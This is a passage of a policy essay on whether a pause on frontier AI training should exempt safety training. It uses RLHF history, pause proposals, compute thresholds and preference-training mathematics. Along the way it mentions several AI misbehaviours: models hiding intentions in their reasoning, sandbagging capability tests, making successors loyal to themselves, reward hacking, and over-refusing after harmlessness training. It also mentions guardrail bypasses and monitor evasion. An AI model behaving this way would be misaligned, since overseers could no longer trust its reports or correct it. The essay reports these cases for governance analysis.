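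Habryka's and Christiano's estimates were closer than their arguments suggested. An extra $10 billion was 2–5% of what Habryka thought the world would invest in AI in 2023, and Christiano was willing to accept that. Christiano estimated that the release of ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks, while Habryka's estimate was about 8 to 16 weeks. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which would mean RLHF brought advanced AI forward by at least four to eight weeks. These estimates are guesses that nobody has a good way to check.

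Another critic argued that Christiano's work on RLHF either made no difference, because other people would have developed it anyway, or did harm by speeding up AI. Christiano answered that doing things sooner and differently matters, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. That is a fair reply, but if timing matters for the benefits, it also matters for the harm. He also conceded that the strongest argument for a negative impact was that safety-minded people had helped to train language models at all, which he considered a bigger issue than RLHF.

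His concession matters to anyone writing an exemption. If a pause in 2019 had exempted safety research, Amodei's team could have applied to train GPT-3 under the exemption and truthfully said that they needed a larger model to study human feedback.

The same history is weaker evidence against repairs. RLHF was a new method that any developer could apply to any language model, whereas teaching a released model to resist one more attack usually relies on known techniques. ChatGPT also drew in money largely by surprising people, which could hardly happen again on that scale now that chatbots are a mass product. And a pause that devoted every computer to customers would do nothing to stop a popular product from attracting investment. (How much preference training adds to a model's own abilities is a separate question, which researchers can test.)

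### What campaigners for a pause propose

Despite this history, campaigners for a pause do not reject safety training altogether in their published proposals. PauseAI (2024) calls for a global pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4 until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. An international agency would have to approve new training runs above a certain size (PauseAI suggests one billion parameters) and would hold regular meetings on the progress of safety research. The proposal doesn't exempt safety training or single it out for prohibition.

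PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* considers the objection that a pause without exceptions would allow too little progress on alignment, so somebody careless would eventually build a dangerous system. The group gives this as one reason to let an agency approve certain training runs. Researchers could then learn from bigger systems, provided they could assure the systems' safety. If they could not, people might still try to enhance human intelligence by other means.

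PauseAI therefore accepts exceptions for training runs that are safe, regardless of their purpose. A developer that wanted to make a large model more honest would have to meet the same standard as one that wanted to make it better at coding. This gives developers no reason to relabel capabilities training as safety training, but the standard is demanding, and alignment researchers may be unable to meet it until they have done the research.

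PauseAI US, a separate organisation, told volunteers at its 2026 conference that it cautiously supports "some technical safety work", according to an attendee's account, *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*. The attendee understood the organisation to be cautious because some supposed safety work is really capability research, and because some depends so heavily on AI companies for models and computing power that the industry can influence it. The attendee did not claim to speak for its leaders. A commenter called the lukewarm support "insane", arguing that alignment matters most because many people will build advanced AI regardless.

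Holly Elmore of PauseAI US expects a pause to help independent researchers. In *Pause World*, she writes that academics cannot keep up now because by the time a study passes peer review, the model it examines is usually at least a year old. If training runs stopped growing, she argues, independent researchers could study the models properly and form a real scientific consensus. She leaves open whether alignment is possible at all, and doesn't discuss whether these researchers could retrain the models they study. None of these proposals is a call for a permanent ban on safety training.

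### New models and experiments under a strict pause

Safety training is easiest to give up for an unreleased model, because no customer depends on the model yet. But under the all-inference rule, a company with a nearly finished model could not complete its safety training, and could use the model only by offering it to customers. OpenAI was in a similar position in September, when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. A strict pause would therefore also need some control over new releases, such as the approval that PauseAI wants for every deployment.

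Experiments that train models are a greater loss. If officials need a month to write better rules, stopping these experiments loses a month of research, and a longer halt loses much more. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, so a purely American slowdown could gain at most a year or so. It would be a poor use of that year to forgo experiments that only the leading companies can run.

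Some research would continue, because the rule would apply only to frontier AI companies. University researchers could still train small models on their own computers. They could also pay to use frontier models and test how they respond, but could not retrain them or examine their weights. Inside the companies, the all-inference rule would be stricter than a ban on training. It would stop even interpretability research, which changes no weights but uses computing power for something other than serving customers.

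### A dangerous fault in a model already in use

A pause without exemptions is hardest to defend when a model that millions of people use turns out to have a fault. If someone found a reliable way to make the model help attack computer networks, the developer, with training stopped, could only withdraw the model or put filters around it.

AI models can be withdrawn after release. In June 2026 the Trump administration forced Anthropic to disable its newest and most powerful models, according to PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*. Anthropic said the government had cited unspecified national security concerns. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told White House officials that researchers had bypassed the guardrails of one model, Fable 5. Within days Anthropic was reportedly in talks to restore access, which suggests that the pressure to reverse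 a withdrawal can be strong.

Withdrawing a model is the right response to some faults even when training is allowed. If a company catches a model trying to make its successor loyal to itself, the AI Futures Project would want the company to withdraw the model until it has good mitigations. During a strict pause, however, the company could not retrain the model as a mitigation, so the model might stay withdrawn until the pause ended.

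Withdrawing a model is too drastic a response to most faults. Customers would lose a tool that their work may depend on, and an older replacement might have the same weakness. In the tests that Bengio and colleagues cite, attackers succeeded so often that hardly any model would stay on the market if every such weakness required withdrawal. Someone would therefore have to decide which faults were serious enough. Developers would also have less reason to look for faults if they could not repair them and might lose a product by finding them.

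Filters cost less than further safety training. A developer can use one model to screen requests before they reach the main model and another to check the answers. But a filter strict enough to stop attackers will also block some security staff who ask similar questions for good reasons. Filters also use computing power, as OpenAI's monitoring system does. The all-inference rule would forbid these checks unless officials counted them as part of serving customers.

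A good filter is usually a trained model. Under the all-inference rule, a developer could instruct an existing model to watch for a new attack, but could not train a dedicated filter on examples of it. A pause that covered only very large training runs would avoid this problem, because filters can be small.

Filters work best against faults with a recognisable form, such as a known trick for getting dangerous instructions. They work less well against an agent that cheats or breaks out of its environment through a long series of steps that each look harmless. If filters can't contain such a fault, the only option left under a strict pause is to withdraw the model, and the government would have to be willing to order that for a product that millions of people use every day.

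## The case for a limited exemption

Several proposals would let some safety work continue during a pause, within a limit that an outsider can check. The limit may apply to the size of a training run or to the risk that a company creates. The developer may instead have to get permission for the work or publish it.

### Small training runs

The most detailed proposal to limit the size of training runs comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft agreement under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt, possibly for decades. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training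 above 10²³ FLOP, the latter mainly to stop people from greatly modifying powerful existing models. Within these limits, runs above 10²² FLOP need approval and smaller ones do not. These rules apply regardless of a run's purpose.

These limits are well below the current frontier. According to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would cost around a million dollars, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, used about four times that much computation.

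Developers rarely publish the size of their refusal training, but a rough estimate is possible. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token the model learns from. Suppose a developer has 100,000 example conversations of 1,000 tokens each, and goes through them three times with a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token. The total is

6 × 10¹¹ × (3 × 10⁸) = 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP,

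or about one fifty-fifth of the amount that needs approval. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP. At that rate the refusal training represents about three hours' work.

Reinforcement learning takes more compute because the model has to generate answers before it can be trained on them. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and scoring it with a reward model of the same size takes another two, so the total is about ten rather than six. The table applies these rules of thumb to hypothetical but plausible runs.

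| Training run | Tokens | Estimated FLOP | Under MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training by imitation, 100 billion parameters | 3 × 10⁸ | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | No approval needed |
| The same with 1 trillion parameters | 3 × 10⁸ | 1.8 × 10²¹ | No approval needed |
| Refusal training by RL, 100 billion parameters, a million answers of 2,000 tokens | 2 × 10⁹ | 2 × 10²¹ | No approval needed |
| RL for honesty on long tasks, 100 billion parameters, a million attempts of 100,000 tokens | 10¹¹ | 10²³ | At the limit for post-training |

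Repairs to models in use would therefore usually fit, even if the assumptions are wrong by a factor of ten. So would most experiments that fine-tune an existing model, such as the one in which researchers trained models to write insecure code. Researchers could also, without asking permission, pre-train a model with about 9 billion parameters on 180 billion tokens, which is enough for small tests of data filtering.

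An unreleased frontier model is a harder case. If its pre-training was complete before the agreement began, the developer could still teach it to refuse harmful requests. But the safety training that OpenAI described in 2026 took place inside long RL runs, and such training quickly reaches the limit, as the last row of the table shows. If officials counted only the learning step, and not the compute used to generate and score tokens, the run in the table would come to 6 × 10²² FLOP and a developer could ask for approval. MIRI acknowledges that methods of counting FLOPs are still ambiguous in places.

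A size limit does not prevent small training runs that improve capabilities. A developer could use the allowance to train a model on solutions to programming problems, or on the output of a more capable model, under any label. MIRI concedes that researchers understand less well how post-training computation affects capability than how pre-training computation does. A fixed limit also weakens over time, because better algorithms and data have cut the computation needed for a given capability by about a factor of three each year. If that continued for three years, the same limit would allow the equivalent of 27 times as much training.

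### Permission for larger runs

Under the draft, a developer planning a run above 10²² FLOP would have to submit its training code, its data and an estimate of the computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility would both have to approve the run in writing, and either could demand changes.

The coalition's technical body could also make exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and for others that its director-general considers safe. An exception could allow a run above 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision, or create a presumption of approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The United States and China could each veto an exception. An earlier version of the draft, *Article IV*, instead required a two-thirds vote of the executive council. It also let a developer go ahead with a medium-sized run if the international agency neither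 answered within 30 days nor asked for more time.

Safety evaluations test a model, and most involve no training. A developer that wanted to do a large alignment training run would therefore have to rely on the general wording about safe activities, and approval would depend on the director-general's opinion of alignment research. A director-general who thinks experiments on powerful models are among the main dangers might well refuse.

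Approval also requires a developer to reveal its work to a rival country. If an American company wanted to train its model against thousands of attacks that still worked on other companies' models, Chinese inspectors would have to approve the run, and the coalition's staff would have supervised access to the attacks. The draft contains rules against copying data, but the company might still prefer to keep the repair below 10²² FLOP, which it probably could for an ordinary repair.

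The draft's rules on methods are a bigger obstacle to alignment research. Runs above 10²² FLOP may use only techniques on an approved list, and inspectors would treat a new method as evidence of illegal research. Alignment researchers who invented a better kind of reward model could test it in small runs, but would have to get it onto the list before using it in larger ones. The technical body can also halt a monitored run that shows "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", which are the intended result when an experiment is meant to produce a badly behaved model.

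The draft restricts research as well as training because, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), better algorithms and hardware gradually lower the amount of training a dangerous AI requires. Scher and colleagues would restrict research on general-purpose AI that would significantly raise capabilities towards superintelligence or dramatically reduce the computation needed to develop such systems. They explicitly permit research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, but name no exception for safety research. Interpretability work that only examines existing models would normally remain legal because it does neither of the things the article restricts.

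Whether a new alignment method is covered could depend on the wording. The earlier *Article VIII* covered any improvement to the methods for creating frontier models that raised capabilities or made AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use. RLHF would have met that description as soon as it made chatbots more useful. The later wording might not have covered it until somebody judged the gain significant.

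A research division would classify restricted work as "controlled" or "banned". Controlled work could continue under monitoring, while nobody could fund, teach or publish banned work. The controlled category could therefore serve as a limited exemption for alignment research that also improves capabilities. But the exemption would depend on the division's judgement of each method, and officials would probably have the least evidence about new methods.

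This is an odd gap in an agreement meant to last until AI is safe to build. Scher and colleagues list several possible conditions for lifting the restrictions, including a strong alignment field with a years-long record of solving problems. They are counting on safety research to continue, so it would make sense to specify which kinds are allowed.

### Safety work that companies must publish

In its August 2026 proposals, the AI Futures Project suggested a way to spare auditors from judging the purpose of each experiment. Companies would have to devote a minimum share of their computing power, such as 25%, to safety research and publish the code and results. They could also donate the computing power to outside safety non-profits. Another 70% would go to external inference, leaving 5% for capability research. In a full pause, a government could apply the same idea by requiring companies to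 use all their computing power for either published safety work or serving customers.

The option relies on competition between companies. A company that used its safety allocation to look for better training methods would pay for all the computing power and then have to publish the results, which its rivals could use. It would do better to spend the allocation on safety, or at least have little reason not to. An auditor would mainly check that the company had published everything, which is easier than deciding what an experiment was for.

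The group would start with a minimum of about 5%, low enough to do little harm even if companies in effect used it all for capabilities. It would raise the minimum only after the rules seemed to produce safety progress without too much capability progress. It also suggests that a government could forbid safety research on the rest of a company's computers, so that safety research would be exempt only if the company published it.

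Publication doesn't stop safety research from improving capabilities. When the group modelled the 25% minimum, it assumed that the work would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of computing power spent directly on capability research. Since companies would have only 5% for capability research, this would double the effective amount. The size of this side effect is an assumption, but even a modest one can matter a great deal when little other capability research is going on.

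Publication also spreads whatever the researchers discover. If a safety project found a much cheaper way to train models, the company running it would gain no lead over other American companies, but they would all have the method when the pause ended. A Chinese company that had not paused could use it immediately. A company with far more computing power than its rivals might still profit from a published method that works only on a very large scale.

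Some safety work is dangerous to publish. To train a model to resist prompt injection, a developer may need a large collection of working attacks, which may also work on other companies' models. Training a model to answer legitimate questions about viruses but refuse to help make a weapon requires examples close to the boundary, some of which could be useful to an attacker. A detailed description of a monitor can show people how to get past it, and a later model could learn this too if the description ends up in its training data.

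The AI Futures Project allows for some secrecy. Companies could withhold certain code with officials' advance approval, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture. Researchers could ask outside auditors for further redactions. The auditors would see the full records and make sure the company still published any progress on capabilities. This should often work for attack data, since a developer can publish its training method and results while keeping the attacks secret. It could release the attacks months later, once other developers had repaired their models, much as security researchers delay publishing details of software flaws.

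However, each redaction requires some of the judgement that publication was meant to avoid. The auditor has to decide whether a redacted passage contains a weapon recipe or a better training method, and some passages might contain both. This is still easier than classifying a company's whole research programme if redactions are rare, but they might not be rare in cybersecurity and biology.

Full transparency has another drawback. The group expects that a company forced to publish everything would keep its production code out of safety experiments to avoid leaking it, so the results would apply less to its actual models. Publication therefore suits general alignment research better than repairs or training an unreleased product, where the most useful work is closely tied to code and data that the company wants to protect.

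By November the group preferred a different approach. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a cap on the share of computing power that companies use for capability research, with independent auditors checking regular disclosures. Safety research falls outside the cap, so it can grow. In their example, a company cuts capability research from 64% to 19% of its computing power and raises other research from 4% to 11%. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. Because the exemption has no upper limit, it depends heavily on how the proposal defines capability activities.

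### Rules about risk

The remaining approach is based on how dangerous a developer's models are, regardless of what the developer calls its training. *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, was an early version. When a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer would stop certain research and development activities. Other developers would hear about the result and stop related work too. They would all resume only after the dangerous capabilities had been analysed and adequate precautions were in place. The pause was selective because work on those precautions had to continue.

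In August the AI Futures Project said that its best guess at the ideal system was a limit on risk, though this would be hard to run well. Several outside organisations would have the same access to each leading company as an employee, and would estimate how much existential risk the company's activities would create over a coming period. The government would set a maximum, perhaps 1% a month, using a weighted average of their estimates. Safety training would need no exemption under this system. A company could train its models as it liked while its risk stayed below the maximum, and training that made a model safer would leave more room under the limit for other work.

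Such a rule could also catch safety training that makes things worse. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a developer could train a model by penalising any bad intentions in that reasoning. The stated aim of this training would be better behaviour, so an exemption based on purpose would probably allow it. But the model might learn to hide its intentions and still act on them. The AI Futures Project lists leaving this reasoning alone among the safer, more expensive practices that a risk limit would reward.

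The group also prefers the timing of a slowdown under a risk limit. A fixed cap on research causes most of its delay while models are still fairly weak, whereas a risk limit would slow companies most when their models are very capable. That is when mistakes are most dangerous and when AI can help most with safety research.

In the group's example, much depends on the estimates. The group supposes that going at full speed from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything would take 18 months and carry a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover. It thinks a risk limit could lower this to about 40% while keeping America ahead of China. With three leading companies, that means a limit of roughly 1% per company per month, which gives a combined chance of 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or about 42%, over 18 months. If the slowdown added another year, the same monthly limit would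 allow a total of about 60%. Regulators would therefore have to lower the limit as development slowed, and nobody yet knows how to measure the risks they would need to base it on.

In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) was most interested in the risk-based option. He also liked the idea of a minimum for safety work but saw obvious problems with defining what would count.

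In November Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic whose ideas had inspired the option of published safety work, argued for blocking companies from using new models internally, rather than moving computing power away from capability research. He mostly had in mind a system in which when a model was ready for use would depend on risk assessments. A developer could finish training a model but could not use it, for example to build its successor, until assessors accepted the risk, so the purpose of the training would matter little.

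A simpler form of this idea is a fixed wait like Anthropic's. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a developer register each version of a new model with an auditor and use it only for safety testing for a set number of days, perhaps 10 at first and eventually 90. The developer could keep training the model during that time. In an emergency, the auditor could let the developer use one named version early to deal with a specific incident, such as damage by a harmful model that a newly repaired one could stop. The body that sets the rules would later confirm or cancel the exception. A pause on training could include a similarly narrow exception for urgent repairs.

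In their reply to Hubinger, *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judged a cap on capability research about as good as restrictions on using new models, or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, because a cap slows development immediately while the restrictions bring more lasting benefits. They thought the difference was small enough that campaigners should push for whichever was politically easier, and said they might change their minds.

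Their colleague Alek Westover objected more strongly to leaving decisions to risk assessments. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) considers a system in which a company must convince outside auditors that a model will neither cause harm nor escape control before deploying it. If the auditors aren't convinced, development stops until the company deals with their concerns. Westover first objects that deployment is only one source of danger. A competitor or a foreign government could steal a training method from a company that had never deployed a dangerous model. Stopping only when a model looks dangerous may also be too late, just as a driver who brakes only at the edge of a cliff may not stop in time.

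The other main objection is that nobody knows how to show that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Companies would be under great pressure to continue and auditors would have no accepted method, so Westover expects the auditors to approve dangerous models. The rule could also discourage companies from running tests in which a model might behave badly, a serious weakness because much safety research consists of looking for bad behaviour. The AI Futures Project had already conceded in August that a limit on near-term risk might give companies too little reason to do long-term alignment research.

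These objections are strongest for new models. Auditors can compare a repaired model with the version it replaces, so they don't need to estimate its total risk, including the chance of human extinction. They could check that the repaired model resists more attacks and scores no higher on tests of dangerous abilities. A company might train a model to do badly on those tests, but the AI Futures Project thinks auditors could often detect this by fine-tuning the model on the relevant tasks and looking for a sudden improvement. The comparison could still miss a rare fault or an ability that nobody thought to test.

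Westover wants risk assessment to inform the pace of development but would not wait for the science of risk assessment to mature. As a stopgap, Westover suggests, the US could limit spending on AI research to zero or a small fraction of its 2026 level, or keep companies from using recent models for that research. Meanwhile, the companies would improve their security and work on alignment "in ways that don't improve capabilities too much". Allowing that alignment work is a limited exemption, and applying it would require a rough estimate of how much safety training improves capabilities.

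## How preference training makes models both safer and more useful

Harmlessness tuning is a form of preference training, and refusal training often is too, so any estimate of how much safety training improves capabilities has to start with this method. Developers also use it to make models better at following instructions, writing and programming, sometimes in the same training run.

### From comparisons to a trained model

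Preference training starts with comparisons between two answers to the same prompt. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people often find comparing answers easier than grading each one, and their comparisons are more reliable.

The developer then fits a reward model, which gives every answer a score *r*. The difference between two scores determines the probability that a person would prefer one answer to the other:

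*P*(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*(B) − *r*(A))).

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. A lead of one point makes it 73%, and two points make it 88%. The developer fits the reward model by adjusting its weights to minimize the average of −log *P*(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer). If the reward model gave the chosen answer a 73% chance of being preferred, this penalty is 0.31. If it gave the rejected answer the same chance, the penalty is 1.31, so a confident mistake gets a larger penalty.

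Statisticians have used this formula, the Bradley-Terry model, since 1952. It does not include people's reasons for preferring an answer. Developers have used it for both instruction training and safety training, as *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) notes.

The last step is RL on the reward model's scores. Because those scores only approximate human judgement, too much of this training leads to reward hacking. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measured this at Anthropic by splitting their comparisons in half and fitting a separate reward model to each half. They trained a language model against one reward model and used the other as a check. The two reward models agreed for about 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used for training gave the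 language model higher scores than the one used as a check.

Developers therefore usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. If π₀(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the starting model gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, and π(*y*|*x*) is the same probability for the model in training, the developer tries to maximise the average of

*r*(*x*, *y*) − β log(π(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*)).

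The first term rewards good answers. The second reduces the reward for answers that have become much more likely than they were at the start, and β sets its strength. A little calculus shows which model would do best on this objective:

π*(*y*|*x*) = π₀(*y*|*x*) exp(*r*(*x*, *y*) / β) / *Z*(*x*),

where *Z*(*x*) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. In other words, ideal preference training takes the answers that the model might already have given and multiplies the chance of each by a factor that grows with its score. A popular variant, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses this relationship to train on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

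### One weight between a safety run and a product run

Suppose a developer has two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, and adds their scores together with a weight *w*:

*r* = *w* × helpfulness + (1 − *w*) × harmlessness.

Suppose a user asks how ransomware spreads through a company's network, and the model can respond in three ways. A full technical answer scores 4 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness. A careful answer, which explains the general method and how to stop it, scores 3 for both. A refusal scores 0 for helpfulness and 4 for harmlessness. Before training, the model gives the full answer 50% of the time, the careful answer 30% and the refusal 20%.

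With *w* = 0.2, the rewards are 0.8 for the full answer, 3.0 for the careful one and 3.2 for the refusal. If β is 1, the formula for the ideal model multiplies each starting probability by the exponential of its reward and rescales the results. The full answer falls to 9%, while the careful answer rises to 50% and the refusal to 41%.

The same run also includes ordinary prompts. Say another user wants help with a spreadsheet formula, and the model is equally likely to give a good answer (helpfulness 4) or a poor one (helpfulness 1). Both answers are completely harmless, so their harmlessness scores are equal and only the weight on helpfulness matters.

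| Weight on helpfulness | Full ransomware answer | Careful ransomware answer | Refusal | Good spreadsheet answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 9% | 50% | 41% | 65% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 54% | 13% | 82% |
| 0.8 | 65% | 32% | 2% | 92% |

Most people would call the run with a weight of 0.2 safety training. The run with a weight of 0.8 improves the product but makes the model slightly more dangerous than it was before. The developer changes only the weight, which is one number in a settings file. Both runs use the same program, prompts, reward models and chips, and about the same number of operations.

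Even the safety run raises the share of good spreadsheet answers from 50% to 65%. The developer could prevent this improvement by setting the weight on helpfulness to zero, but the model would then refuse the ransomware question about 63% of the time, including when a network's defender asked it.

Researchers often change such weights. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) trained Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with five weights between 0.2 and 0.8 to map the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. Safe RLHF replaces the weight with a limit. The developer maximises helpfulness while keeping average harm below a threshold (*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, 2026). Despite the method's name, a developer who raises the threshold can use it mainly to make a product more helpful.

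Developers can also balance helpfulness and safety through the mix of prompts, without writing a weight into the program. In the final RL stage described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek added up a reward for correct reasoning, a reward for general behaviour and a small one for not mixing languages. Each general prompt came from either a helpfulness dataset or a safety dataset, and the matching reward model scored the answer. DeepSeek had trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers and the safety model on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. The stage lasted 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400, because longer use led to reward hacking. If a pause had exempted only the safety part of this stage, DeepSeek would have had to separate it from a run that also taught mathematics and programming. Alibaba and Xiaomi have used much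 the same method, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

### InstructGPT

The two experiments that established preference training for general-purpose assistants date from early 2022. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them on some 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used these comparisons to train a reward model. Finally, they trained the model with RL on another 31,000 prompts. They did this with versions of GPT-3 with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters.

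Contractors then compared answers to prompts from customers whose data had not been used in training. They preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the untuned 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions. In tasks where the answer had to come from a given text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

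The small model had learned to do what people asked, but it still trailed the large one in some ways. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short description, it got 55% right, while the large untuned GPT-3 got 78%. When the researchers asked GPT-3 what a list in a piece of code was for, it replied with four multiple-choice options. InstructGPT explained the list, though not quite correctly. GPT-3 did answer the question in about half of its attempts, so it had some of this ability without the training.

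InstructGPT was alignment research, but it involved little harmlessness training. Contractors producing the training data put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness. The resulting model usually followed harmful instructions, and when the researchers told it to be offensive, its output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. InstructGPT's stated aim was to make a model act as its users intended, so an exemption for alignment training would probably have covered it, but an exemption for harmlessness tuning would not have.

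The training also made the model worse at some standard tests. Mixing more of GPT-3's original pre-training text into RL largely solved this. The table gives scores for the largest model with no examples in its prompt.

| Test | GPT-3 | After RL | After RL with pre-training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (SQuAD) | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| Questions that need counting or arithmetic (DROP) | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
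| French to English translation | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| Common sense (HellaSwag) | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

DROP scores barely recovered without examples in the prompt, but recovered most of the loss with them. These losses are an early measurement of the safety tax. The remedy used eight examples of pre-training text for every RL attempt, which complicates a pause on pre-training. Officials would have to decide whether an alignment run may include pre-training to keep the model from getting worse.

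All this took very little computing power. The RL run for the largest model used 60 petaflop/s-days (one is a day's work at 10¹⁵ operations a second), compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's pre-training. Sixty petaflop/s-days is about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, half the size at which MIRI's draft agreement would require approval. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was more cost-effective at the time than training larger models. A company that could not train larger models during a pause would have even more reason to spend money on alignment.

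### Anthropic's helpful and harmless assistant

Bai and colleagues trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness from the start. They had crowdworkers talk to a model and choose between two answers at each turn. In some conversations, the crowdworkers asked for ordinary help and chose the more helpful answer. In others, they tried to provoke the model into something harmful, such as helping to plan a bank robbery, and chose the *more* harmful answer, which the researchers treated as the worse one. The researchers trained models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, on both kinds of comparison.

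Preference training made small models worse at a wide range of tasks on standard tests. The two largest models, with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters, improved when the prompt contained no examples and stayed about the same when it did. The researchers add that the comparisons used for training came mostly from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, which may have put the small models at a disadvantage.

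Bai and colleagues also gave the usual preference training, which contained almost no code, to models that had already trained on Python code. The large models then solved more programming problems. The researchers thought this was probably because the models had become better at following instructions in general. The gain was modest, and a well-chosen prompt improved the original model slightly more.

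Helpfulness and harmlessness also conflicted. A reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons did much worse than chance at picking the less harmful answer, and one trained only on harmlessness comparisons did much worse than chance at picking the more helpful one. Some early assistants responded to anything slightly sensitive by recommending therapy. Training had pushed refusal too far because refusing is easy to learn and gets a high harmlessness score. The comparisons had also taught the models which answers to avoid, but not how to handle a harmful request well.

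The researchers partly fixed this fault in safety training by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts, which also improve the product. The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness affected larger models less. When the researchers increased the weight on harmlessness tenfold, the smallest reward model's accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4%, while the largest one's fell by only 1.5%.

Bai and colleagues reported that alignment training had "essentially no cost to performance". This was good news for safety researchers who feared that companies would avoid such training, but it is a concern for anyone designing a pause. The test scores come from models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, so they do not show how much of the gain was due to harmlessness training. Christiano and Habryka disagreed about whether this line of research sped up AI as a whole.

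### New abilities or old ones

Bai and colleagues also asked whether this training teaches a model new skills or makes it concentrate on some of the things it could already do, a question they called subtle and perhaps ill-defined. Researchers have since studied it mostly in RL on mathematics and programming, where a program checks the answers. That work bears on preference training only indirectly, but the final step is much the same in both.

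The usual measure is pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models of up to 32 billion parameters before and after RL. The RL-trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter original model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts. The researchers read the working for the hardest problems and usually found at least one sound solution, so lucky guesses do not explain the result. They concluded that RL had made good solutions more frequent without adding new ones. Training a model to imitate a stronger one did add new solutions.

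Later experiments support this. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The original model solved all of them when given up to 64 attempts at each. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) found that fixing only the first two tokens of a pre-trained model's answer, without changing its weights, brought its performance close to that of the RL-trained version.

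Evidence on preference training itself is thinner. *Sequent-Prover* (2026), a project on computer-checkable logical reasoning, compared a 4-billion-parameter model after imitation training with the same model after DPO. Both versions solved the same 7,213 problems at least once. The DPO version solved 25 others and failed 8 that the earlier version had solved, so DPO mainly made the model more reliable. The result of Bai and colleagues' programming test differed from Yue and colleagues' findings, because Bai's preference-trained model kept its lead with up to 100 attempts. But a prompt could produce a similar gain, which suggests that the model already had the ability before preference training.

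There is also a theoretical argument that RLHF adds no abilities. In the formula for the ideal model, training multiplies the starting probability of each answer, so an answer that starts at zero stays at zero. *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* (2025) uses similar reasoning to reach this conclusion, but it counts a model as having an ability if the model gives the correct answer any probability above zero. This definition is far too generous. Language models give almost every string of words some tiny probability, so by this standard an untrained model can already prove any theorem. Yue and colleagues admit that even random typing would succeed with enough attempts, which is why they stopped at about a thousand.

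Other researchers think RL does create abilities. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) proposes that RL improves simple steps until the model can combine them into solutions that were previously out of reach. If a task takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it will complete the task about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate for each step to 95%, it will complete the task 36% of the time. The ability to do the whole task is then new for any practical purpose, even though the model could already do every step.

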